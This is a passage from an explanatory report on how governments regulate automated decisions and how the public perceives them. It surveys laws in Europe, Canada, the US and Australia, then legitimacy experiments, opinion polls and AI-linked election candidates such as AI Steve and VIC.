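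Germany's general rule is narrower. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Software may therefore add up wages but not decide whether hardship justifies waiving a debt. Under a separate provision for social benefits, software may decide a case when nothing about it calls for an official, but the agency must consider relevant information from the claimant that the automated process would miss, such as the letter from Ms Hart's landlord.

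Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive, but it keeps strict limits on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must tell people about significant fully automated decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so if the manager opens only thirty of her 900 files, the decisions in the other 870 would probably still count as fully automated.

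The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before a decision is made. Its high-risk category includes many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, and systems that help judges research or apply the law. Developers must test these systems, document them and build in logging. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, register the system and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act requires that overseers can stay alert to automation bias, although Green's evidence suggests that this may not be enough. After a decision, the people affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

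Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

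Even then, the AI Act will not cover failures like some of the worst earlier ones. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Article 22 would be more useful against such a scheme.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, sets stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects (level I) to irreversible ones (level IV). It must publish the assessment before using the system. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Wrongly refusing a family help with rent might count as level II if the department considers the money easy to repay, or level III if it considers the effects of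 losing a home. Since the department completes the questionnaire itself, it has a reason to take the more optimistic view.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 sets rules for "high-impact" AI systems, those whose output is a principal basis for federal decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind state agencies, so it would not have covered the Idaho or Arkansas programs.

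Australia has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one. A consultation paper by the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised such decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. The consultation closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still working on its own framework, according to a news report republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026).

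Australian agencies can seek authority to automate decisions one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns them that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets software make discretionary decisions, and whether the software would apply fixed criteria where each case needs individual judgment. Germany's general rule would forbid automating such decisions, but in Australia parliament decides bill by bill.

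| | Before the decision | During the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A law, a contract or explicit consent must allow full automation | A person must take part unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Germany, section 35a | A legal provision must permit full automation | The software may not exercise discretion or judgment | Ordinary objections and appeals |
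| UK Act of 2025 | Strict limits on using sensitive data | Full automation usually allowed | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Testing, registration and a rights assessment | Logs and trained overseers | An explanation of the system's role |
| Canada's directive | A published impact assessment | A person decides at levels III and IV | Reasons and a route to challenge the decision |
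| US memorandum | Testing and an impact assessment | Monitoring and human oversight | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| Australia | Express authority in legislation | Depends on the statute | Ordinary review, plus any safeguards in the statute |

Several of these rules depend on how much a person contributed to the decision. The British test is whether human involvement was meaningful, the American test is whether the output was a principal basis for the decision, and the CJEU asked whether lenders drew strongly on the score. None sets a numerical threshold, and an agency without records of how its officials use the software cannot tell whether the rules apply to its decisions.

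The rules also differ in how much the claimant must do. In Britain, Ms Hart would have to notice the error and ask for a person to review the decision. Many victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme failed to do this in time. A Canadian department would have to assess the system before using it to refuse anyone, even if nobody complained. This duty protects people who do not appeal, but only if someone checks the assessment.

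### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence that agencies follow these rules. Researchers who built a public register of Canadian government AI in 2024 found about 300 uses, but federal departments had published fewer than 30 impact assessments. The directive does not cover every use of AI, so the gap does not prove that departments broke the rules, but outsiders cannot tell which systems the departments considered exempt. There can be no record of compliance with the main duties of the EU's AI Act until those duties take effect.

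After the Arkansas judge barred the care formula in May 2018, the state brought it back through an emergency rule. The judge held the agency in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the agency "appears to have circumvented" the judge's ruling by going to the legislature, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told the newspaper that the formula had cut most recipients' care from about eight hours a day to about five. Legislators on one panel backed rules that kept the formula for the time being, though one of them told protesters it was not the system they wanted.

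In Idaho, the claimants won at every stage, and in 2016 the state agreed to develop a new system with their help. By 2024 it had not introduced one, and the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who oversees compliance, to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho reported, on a page last updated in November 2025, that the work had not yet produced a fair system, nearly fourteen years after the first claimants sued.

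## Survey experiments on what people accept

Researchers mostly use survey experiments to study perceived legitimacy, which is whether the people affected by a decision accept it, regardless of whether it was lawful. They randomly assign participants to read different accounts of a decision and compare their answers. This can show how much a particular change, such as adding a human reviewer, alters people's opinion, which an ordinary poll of how many people dislike automated decisions does not measure.

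### Procedural justice

Many of these experiments test a theory associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, Tyler argued that people obey the police and courts largely because they think these authorities act fairly, and not only because they fear punishment. This kind of fairness, which researchers call procedural justice, includes letting people tell their side of the story, applying rules neutrally and treating people with respect. Tyler found that even people who lost were more willing to accept the result if they thought the process had been fair.

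The theory makes no clear prediction about software. Ms Hart might think a program more neutral than Mr Lowe because it cannot dislike her, but she might feel that it had not listened to her. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) cites later research that challenges the theory, in which people who disagreed with an American court's ruling tended to think the court less legitimate.

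Procedural justice research measures what people believe about a procedure, and those beliefs can be mistaken. If a council gave Ms Hart a courteous hearing that could not change the result, she might leave more satisfied than if it had corrected the payroll record without speaking to her.

### Vignettes and conjoint experiments

The simplest design uses *vignettes*, which are short stories that differ in one feature. Half the participants might read that Mr Lowe refused Ms Hart's claim, while the other half read that software refused it for the same reason. If 55 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second find the refusal acceptable, then apart from chance variation, the gap of 8 percentage points is due to whether a person or software made the decision.

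A *conjoint experiment* varies many features at once. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran one with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Each participant compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas and five for residents' parking permits, and chose the system they preferred in each pair. The systems differed in how much of the decision the algorithm made, how accurate it was, what an application cost, whether applicants could appeal, and whether the public could find out how the algorithm worked. Visa systems also differed in who had developed the algorithm, and parking systems in whether the council shared applicants' data.

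In one pair, the first system cost £10 per application and was 99 per cent accurate, and anyone could ask for details of how it worked. The second cost £100, was 80 per cent accurate and was secret. A single choice between them doesn't show which of these differences mattered to the person choosing. But a computer set each feature at random, so over thousands of choices the accurate systems were, on average, no cheaper or more open than the inaccurate ones.

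Researchers can therefore compare how often people chose systems with each feature. Suppose people chose 60 per cent of the systems that were 99 per cent accurate and 38 per cent of those that were 80 per cent accurate. The difference, 22 percentage points, is the effect of accuracy, averaged over all the other features. If people chose 52 per cent of the systems in which an official made most of the decision and 47 per cent of those in which the algorithm made all of it, the effect of human involvement would be 5 points. These effects depend on the range of values the researchers choose for each feature. Cost would have mattered much less to participants if the most expensive visa system had cost £15 instead of £1,000.

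The percentages in that example are invented, but their order matches what Horvath and colleagues found. Accuracy and cost had much larger effects than human involvement. People also preferred systems that allowed appeals, disclosed how they worked, kept personal data private and did not rely on a private company's algorithm.

People liked a system best when an official made 75 per cent of the decision in two of the three kinds of case that the researchers tested: visas, and parking permits that depended only on where someone lived. But for parking permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred the official to make only 25 per cent of the decision. Solove and Matsumi might have expected the opposite, since they think circumstances like caring responsibilities call for human judgment. Perhaps participants worried that officials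 with so much discretion would have favourites.

It is also unclear what participants took the percentages to mean. A 75% share for Mr Lowe could mean that he decides three claims in four himself, or that he decides every claim and gives the software's recommendation a quarter of the weight, and these arrangements would be very different for Ms Hart.

### AI alone or AI with a human

The clearest evidence that people prefer human involvement comes from an experiment on the European Union's budget, which Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published in 2020. In April 2019 they recruited 572 members of a German online panel, who were more educated and more interested in politics than most people. Everyone saw the same pie chart of EU spending. One group read that politicians had decided the budget, another that an AI system had decided it alone, and a third that the system had proposed it and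 politicians had passed it. The table shows how the second and third groups' average ratings differed from the first group's, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can influence the decision | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The procedure is fair and appropriate | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
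| I accept and agree with the budget | 0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

The first row measures input legitimacy, the second throughput legitimacy, and the last two output legitimacy. AI alone did worse than politicians alone on every measure, although Starke and Lünich had expected it to do better on output because its supporters promise better results. When politicians passed the AI's proposal, ratings of the procedure and the result were about the same as for politicians alone, but people thought they had less influence. Ratings of influence were already low for politicians alone, averaging 1.90.

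Participants seemed to care more about who passed the budget than who wrote it. They rated the joint process 4.2 out of 5 for how automated it was, almost as high as the 4.5 they gave to AI alone, yet they accepted its budget as readily as one from politicians. A government could therefore gain most of the acceptance it wanted by having ministers approve whatever a system proposed. The experiment did not test whether people would still accept the budget if they learned that the politicians had passed it without reading it.

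Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) ran three studies of people in the UK for *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* Participants wanted AI to have some weight in decisions, but considerably less than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise rather than decide alone. They thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content, which might include bus timetables but not asylum policy. They also thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to citizens' influence or a sound procedure.

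These findings seem hard to reconcile with those in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018; published in a journal in 2022). They asked people to forecast political events and whether offenders would commit new crimes, and gave them advice from different sources. Researchers can measure trust in such advice by how far people revise their forecasts. Someone who puts an offender's chance of reoffending at 40 per cent, is advised that it is 60, and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the advice. People trusted algorithms more than other sources, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had been told that humans were just as good at the task. In a conjoint experiment, participants also cared little about several features of algorithms that worry scholars.

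The two sets of findings probably differ because one concerns advice and the other concerns decisions. A head teacher may trust a snow forecast completely without wanting the forecaster to decide whether to close the school. People want a person to have the final say, but that person may give the algorithm's advice a great deal of weight, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human involvement as a safeguard.

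Acceptance also depends on what the decision is about. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, Raviv (2025) reports experiments in a national US survey in which people were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions designed to assist. Waldman and Martin found that the importance of the decision also mattered. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of 294 rated decisions made by a computer program, and another of 305 rated the same decisions made by people. Each participant read 30 vignettes and rated how far they agreed that the decision in each was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to 100.

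Other things being equal, respondents rated a program that decided on parole 14 points lower than one that chose which potholes to fix. They rated a program that allocated medical services about as low as the parole one, although it was meant to help patients. But each vignette also described the program's mistakes, which in the medical case meant wrongly denying patients care. People may be happy for software to give help but not to withhold it, and a benefits system like Ms Hart's does both.

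The vignettes also varied the safeguards. Ratings averaged −26 if the organisation had neither told the public about the program nor arranged oversight, −4 if it had told the public, and 9 if it had hired a professional to oversee the decisions. Decisions by unsupervised people averaged −9, below a supervised program but well above a program with neither safeguard. Oversight made little difference for decisions about potholes but a large one for parole, where it raised the rating by 19 points compared with telling the public.

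The last result offers limited reassurance because the vignettes stated only that the organisation had hired someone to oversee the decision, not that this person read the files or could change the outcome. A council could truthfully say the same of the manager who opens thirty of the 900 refusals in her queue. Green's worry that a duty of oversight can make a bad algorithm look respectable therefore seems to apply to the public as well as to agencies.

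### Which human

"A human decision" can mean very different things to different people. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested this with an invented news story about a local government choosing between police officers and a red-light camera to make a dangerous junction safer. The story included a photograph of either two black or two white officers.

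The participants were 116 black and 278 white Americans. According to a French summary of Miller and Keiser, 43 per cent of black participants preferred the camera when the officers in the photograph were black, and 59 per cent when they were white. On a related measure that took account of fairness, the share rose from 45 to 69 per cent. Black participants who saw white officers were also more likely than those who saw black officers to rank the chance of a search among the two most important considerations (36 per cent against 16). The photographs made no significant difference to white participants.

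The French summary describes the difference between 43 and 59 per cent as statistically significant, but the experiment had only 116 black participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

In a conjoint experiment reported in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey also found that participants preferred officials from racial minorities. Someone who expects unfair treatment from an official has a good reason to prefer a machine, at least until she learns how the machine works. Red-light cameras are an unusually favourable case for machines because they record what a driver did and apply one rule to everyone, but a risk score trained on arrests could reproduce the unfair treatment she wanted to avoid.

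### Whether results matter more than procedure

Participants in the budget experiment all saw the same budget, yet accepted it less when an AI system had decided it alone, so the procedure itself affects acceptance. To find out whether the procedure or the result matters more, researchers have to vary both.

Waldman and Martin described decision-makers that were wrong between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. Programs that were wrong 10 per cent of the time received an average rating of 18, and those wrong half the time received −26, a fall of 43 points. Moving from no safeguards to human oversight raised ratings by 35 points, so accuracy and procedure mattered about equally over these ranges. Hiring an overseer, instead of only announcing that a program made the decisions, raised the rating by 11 points, about as much as cutting the error rate by 10 percentage points.

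That comparison should worry claimants, because it suggests that an agency whose program goes from wrongly refusing 100 people in every 1,000 to wrongly refusing 200 could repair its reputation by hiring a supervisor who corrected none of the extra mistakes. Waldman and Martin had expected people to mind mistakes more when the decision was important, but each increase in the error rate lowered ratings by about the same amount for decisions about potholes as for decisions about parole. People were also harder on human error. Each additional 10 percentage points of mistakes lowered ratings by 15 points for human decision-makers and 11 for programs.

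People may care most about whether a decision favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu tested this in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about an algorithm that decides who receives a special status on the site, and were told whether it would approve them. They rated the algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against particular groups.

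That result supports Tyler's critics, but the algorithm belonged to a private platform and offered a professional advantage, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to losing a benefit. It also does not refute Tyler, who did not claim that results were unimportant. The two findings are compatible if people judge a procedure more favorably when they win and also accept a loss more readily when the procedure seems fair. Satisfaction among tenants whose claims the council paid is therefore very weak evidence that its procedure is fair, and the council would learn more from tenants whose claims it correctly refused.

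*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested procedural justice more directly, in two experiments that asked Americans how fair they found proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They rated human judges as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. An AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

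Participants' reasons for preferring human judges were also unexpected. They had stronger doubts about whether the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than about whether it would let the parties speak or understand their point of view. Part of the public's objection might therefore disappear as AI systems become more accurate and people learn that they have. An objection based on dignity would remain, and some participants may have held one. The comparison was also between a good machine procedure and a poor human one. When a human judge offered the same hearing and the same quality of explanation as the AI, people still preferred the human.

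### Explanations

An agency can be open about an algorithm by giving outsiders access to the code or by explaining to each person why the algorithm reached its result. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared how these two approaches affect trust in two scenarios. One was a refused visa application, where officials had little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they had more. Explanations had a stronger effect than access to the code, and to some extent they also increased trust in the human official involved. But the effects were not consistent across the scenarios.

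The result makes sense from Ms Hart's point of view. If the council published 40,000 lines of code, she still would not know that an old payroll record was the problem. But an expert might find the twelve-month address rule in the code and get the council to correct it for everyone. The measure that raises trust the most could therefore do less to fix the fault.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated Grimmelikhuijsen's Dutch experiment in China. Explanations again increased trust, and the effects of transparency were greater where officials had more discretion. Unlike in the original, access to the code also mattered. The benefit of explanations is thus not limited to the Netherlands, but two countries are too few to tell whether the different result for access reflects politics, culture or chance.

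For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues built a mock version of software that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. In an experiment with 717 people, some received an explanation of the procedure, some the reason for the recommendation, and some both. All three kinds of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the outcome they wanted.

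The finding that *any* explanation helps is only partly good news, because bad decisions come with explanations too. A 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues shows how little a reason may need to contain. A researcher approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said only that she had to make copies, which added no information. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24 per cent agreed in both cases), while the real one still helped.

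People about to lose their rent money may likewise read an explanation more critically than people in a survey, but they would need to know enough to find the mistake. Robodebt's letters gave a plausible-sounding reason, a mismatch between tax records and reported income, but the department did not warn people about the averaging. Explaining the averaging in the letter would have helped them dispute the debt, while praising the accuracy of the tax office's records might have persuaded them to pay it.

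Researchers can tell a useful explanation from a merely persuasive one by including wrong decisions in the experiment. Suppose half the participants accept an unexplained refusal, whether it is right or wrong. With an explanation, 65 per cent accept the right refusals and 62 per cent the wrong ones. The explanation has increased acceptance but barely helped people tell right refusals from wrong ones. If instead 65 per cent accepted the right refusals and 20 per cent the wrong ones, the explanation would have helped them do so, even though total acceptance had fallen. An agency that measures only trust would choose the first explanation, while those who think governments owe citizens explanations would choose the second.

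### What newer experiments change

Most of these experiments took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When participants imagined "a computer program" or "an algorithm", they probably did not picture something that could read a landlord's letter and ask about it. A hearing before an AI judge was hypothetical then, but a language model can now hold a conversation about a case. The older figures may therefore understate how much people would accept from current systems, or how much they would fear them.

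Newer experiments have refined the older findings more than overturned them. Researchers used a factorial experiment, which like a conjoint experiment varies several features at once, to test how people respond to learning about the benefits and risks of AI in public administration. Learning about efficiency gains increased people's trust in institutions but reduced their sense of control. Both fell sharply when the researchers emphasized the risks of delegating authority. A government that wants people's trust therefore has a motive to publicize the efficiency gains and not the risks, much as Rosário did not mention ChatGPT until his ordinance had passed.

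In Waldman and Martin's experiment, programs that the public had not been told about received the lowest ratings. The vignette told participants about the software, but real claimants who receive no notice cannot object to it until someone reveals it. The ratings therefore do not show that governments lose support by keeping such programs secret.

Information can increase support for government use of AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a deliberative poll in Norway, in which participants answered questions, learned about and discussed the subject, and then answered again. They considered the use of AI to place refugees, help unemployed people into work and decide on parole, and became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses. Their final opinions are better informed than a reaction to a short vignette, but depend on what the organisers chose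 to tell them. A briefing that included Michigan's false findings of fraud might have had a different effect.

Evidence from outside Europe and North America is still limited. Besides the Chinese replication, there is a comparison of Japan and the UK, which found both more support for AI in public administration and more caution about it in Japan. British attitudes were more divided by ideology. Trust in government was associated with greater acceptance in both countries, so it is risky to apply a result from one country to another, or to the same country after a scandal.

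These experiments also mostly concern software that decides cases or advises officials, not an AI system with a title like Diella's. The budget experiment comes closest, because politicians allocate the EU's money. Its participants objected to AI most when it acted alone. A virtual minister with real power would resemble that arrangement, but Diella does not because it has no legal power.

### Hypothetical stakes

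Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes judging what should happen to someone else, with no benefit or prison sentence of their own at stake. Many were people who answer surveys for money. In the British experiment, they chose a visa system that few of them would ever have to use. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what voters would tolerate, since voters also judge most policies without being directly affected, but weaker evidence of how Ms Hart would react to being refused.

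Researchers also measure different outcomes. Rating legitimacy on a slider, preferring one system to another, revising a forecast and obeying a decision are distinct, and Tyler's theory is mainly about obedience. Someone may think a refusal is illegitimate and still comply because she lacks the means to challenge it.

The council could test acceptance with real decisions. It could send a random half of refused claimants its usual letter and the other half a letter identifying the evidence behind the refusal, then record who appealed and who won. If the second letter worked well, fewer people would appeal against correct refusals and more would appeal against wrong ones. The council would also have to telephone a sample of those who did not appeal, because people who never received the letter could be mistaken for people who accepted the decision. In the Robodebt pilots, some letters went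 to old addresses.

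## Opinion polls, votes and protests

Opinion polls estimate how many people in a country would let an AI system decide, which survey experiments do not measure. Evidence of how people actually behave comes from elections in which AI candidates have stood, protests against a grading algorithm in England, and records of appeals.

### Giving legislators' seats to an algorithm

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) found that 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving some of their legislators' seats to an algorithm. The Spanish university asked people whether they favoured having fewer human members in their national parliament and letting an AI algorithm fill the vacant places, using their data "to maximise your interests". The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Support reached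 66 per cent in Spain, but most people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK opposed the idea. Sixty per cent of Americans also opposed it, while 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour.

The university's summary said that over half of Europeans supported "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", but the question did not go that far. It would also cover a country that gave an algorithm 20 of its 600 seats, which would leave elected members in control. The question also assumed that the algorithm would serve each respondent's interests, which no legislator can do for everyone. In a vote on rent controls, for example, it could not maximise the interests of both a tenant and her landlord.

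IE University's poll let people answer only that they were strongly or somewhat in favour, or strongly or somewhat against. King's College London's *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (2025) describes how much the lack of a neutral option can affect results in polls on another subject. When one survey let young Britons answer "neither agree nor disagree", 13 per cent did so, whereas another survey made everyone choose a side. If two in every 100 Europeans in IE University's poll had answered "don't know" instead of "somewhat in favour", it would not have found a majority in favour.

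The university had found much less support two years earlier, in January 2019, when it polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The two figures do not show that support doubled, because the researchers had changed both the question and the list of countries, though support may have grown.

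An American poll for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, used much blunter wording. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, pollsters asked 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy, according to The Washington Times (2025). Rasmussen Reports headlined the result *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, but 49 per cent were opposed. More respondents strongly opposed the proposal (35 per cent) than strongly supported it (21 per cent). The poll also left out everyone over 39, and in IE University's survey a majority of people over 55 were against giving seats to an algorithm.

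The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, regularly surveys about 1,000 people across some 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. However, its *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that only 38 per cent of participants in three rounds between March and August 2025 thought that AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. In a later round with 1,103 participants, 36.6 per cent agreed.

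Perhaps a fifth of people trust a chatbot more than a politician but do not think it would govern better. The experiments similarly suggested that people can trust an algorithm's advice without wanting it to make the decision. Participants in the later round strongly preferred AI that helped them understand issues and make up their own minds.

These are global averages. The project surveys about 15 people per country in each round, which is too few to show what Albanians or Australians think. It also collects answers through an AI-assisted online interface, which may put off people who avoid AI.

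### Decisions about benefits and parole

Support drops when the question is about the respondent's own case. In IE University's 2021 survey, 70 per cent of Europeans said they would rather have a human than AI decide on their social welfare payments, even though the question began by stating that AI is often more accurate than humans. Some of the people who would give an algorithm a seat in parliament must therefore have preferred a human to decide their benefits.

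The best British evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. When asked about this use, 47 per cent thought it beneficial and 59 per cent were concerned, up from 44 per cent two years earlier. The two surveys had somewhat different samples, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

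People could see advantages in AI and still worry about it. The most common hopes were that it would make welfare decisions faster and easier (52 per cent) and save money (43 per cent). The most common fears were that officials would rely on it too much and that it would not account for individual differences (60 per cent each). Ms Hart's council could make both mistakes. Concern was higher among Black respondents, at 71 per cent. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need welfare, were also more inclined than others to think AI's drawbacks outweighed its advantages.

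In the same survey, 63 per cent were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affected their lives, and 65 per cent said a way to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. Only 8 per cent thought accuracy was more important than an explanation. In the British conjoint experiment, by contrast, accuracy had one of the largest effects on which visa system people chose. The experiment gave participants each system's accuracy, while the survey asked about a general principle. It is easier for people to insist on explanations when they haven't been told that the system providing them makes twenty more mistakes in every hundred cases.

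Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found similar opinions in the United States in an online survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, between 45 and 54 per cent did not want AI used at all. For parole, 26 per cent would let AI assist.

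Familiarity with AI has not removed this reluctance. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the 2026 survey. Almost half of daily users were worried about the technology. Respondents had chosen to join online panels, so the sample probably included too many people comfortable with computers.

*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that 52 per cent of British respondents thought the government should consult the public before introducing AI in public services, while one in five would leave the decision to experts. Asked what should matter more in deciding whether to use it, 46 per cent chose public support and 18 per cent chose saving money, which Robodebt's ministers had started with.

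### Dislike of politicians

Pollsters often attribute support for AI government to disappointment with human government. Diego Rubio of IE University linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reported. His colleague Oscar Jonsson gave a similar explanation in 2021, as did the Heartland Institute's Donald Kendal in 2025. The explanation is plausible, but none of the three polls tested it. A poll could do so by, for example, asking a random half of respondents about replacing judges instead of legislators.

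IE University's figures suggest that distrust of politicians does not fully explain support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Spain, Italy and Estonia, the three countries most in favour of the idea, were also the three most in favour of letting AI decide welfare payments. People there may distrust civil servants as well as politicians, or they may like AI more than people elsewhere do.

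Distrust of government can also reduce support for AI when the government would be using it. In the comparison of Japan and the UK, people who trusted their government were more willing to accept AI in public administration. Someone who thinks ministers are dishonest may support an algorithm that replaces them but not one they control.

The Rutgers surveys provide a clearer sign that politics affects these answers. In late 2024, under a Democratic president, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Improvements in AI alone cannot explain why their views moved in opposite directions, since both groups had seen the same improvements. Many people were probably thinking about who was likely to control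 the technology.

Albania would be the obvious place to study this because its government appointed a virtual minister, Diella, as an answer to corruption, but pollsters do not seem to have published a survey that asks Albanians about Diella. *RCC Survey* (Manushi, 2026) reports a regional survey in which 92 per cent of Albanians said corruption was widespread. Distrust of officials could lead people either to welcome Diella or to suspect whoever controls it.

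### Candidates who promised to follow an AI system

Voters have had a few chances to vote for an AI system. Election law generally requires a human candidate, so in each case a person stood for office and promised to follow the system or the opinions it collected.

| | How the AI was to decide | Who would have held office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda, for mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | By analysing city data and residents' petitions and estimating the effects of each proposal | Matsuda | About 4,000 votes (9%), third of three |
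| Synthetic Party, for Denmark's parliament, 2022 | A chatbot called Leader Lars drew policies from the writings of fringe parties | The party's human members | Never reached the ballot |
| AI Steve, for the UK Parliament in Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | By gathering ideas in conversations with voters, for volunteers to score | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 votes (0.3%), last |
| VIC, for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | By making the mayor's decisions itself | Victor Miller, a librarian | 327 of 11,036 votes (3.0%), fourth of six |
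| Gaitana IA, for Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress, 2026 | By summarising bills and counting its members' opinions | Carlos Redondo Rincón in the Senate and Luz Rincón in the lower house | Under 3,000 votes (less than 2%) |

VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, would have received the most authority. Miller promised to be its "humble meat avatar", according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*. VIC used a model from OpenAI, which shut VIC down during the campaign for breaking a rule against political campaigning, and Miller had to relaunch it. If he had won and kept his promise, an unelected company could have stopped the Cheyenne mayor's office from making decisions.

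Gaitana's creators offered something closer to direct democracy. Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* described a plan in which the system would turn a 200-page bill into five infographics, collect its online community's views and classify them as yes or no. The humans in Congress would then vote with the majority. After the election, co-founder Natalia Aase described a looser arrangement to Acosta (2026), in *Gaitana IA*. At least 100 people would have to approve a decision, and the people holding the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". She also stressed that humans led the project, and that Gaitana organised users' input and was not a generative system like ChatGPT.

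A vote for Gaitana or AI Steve was mostly a vote for consulting the public more often. Endacott, the candidate behind AI Steve, also promised to support policies that a majority of his volunteers approved. People who wanted more consultation might still have doubted a system's security or wondered who would check that it had counted opinions correctly. Ynetnews reported that Gaitana's community had more than 10,000 members, at least three times the number who voted for it, although some members may have been unable to vote for the Indigenous seats.

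These results are weak evidence that voters reject government by AI, because almost all candidates without a major party or a well-known name lose. In Cheyenne's primary, two human candidates received fewer votes than VIC. AI Steve did badly even for an outsider, but the Official Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running British joke party, also averaged fewer than 300 votes per seat contested that year. Matsuda came last in Tama, but only a few hundred votes behind the runner-up, since the sitting mayor took about 80 per cent of the vote. The Synthetic Party needed just over 20,000 supporters' signatures to stand and had collected about a dozen shortly before the election, but most new Danish parties also fail to collect enough.

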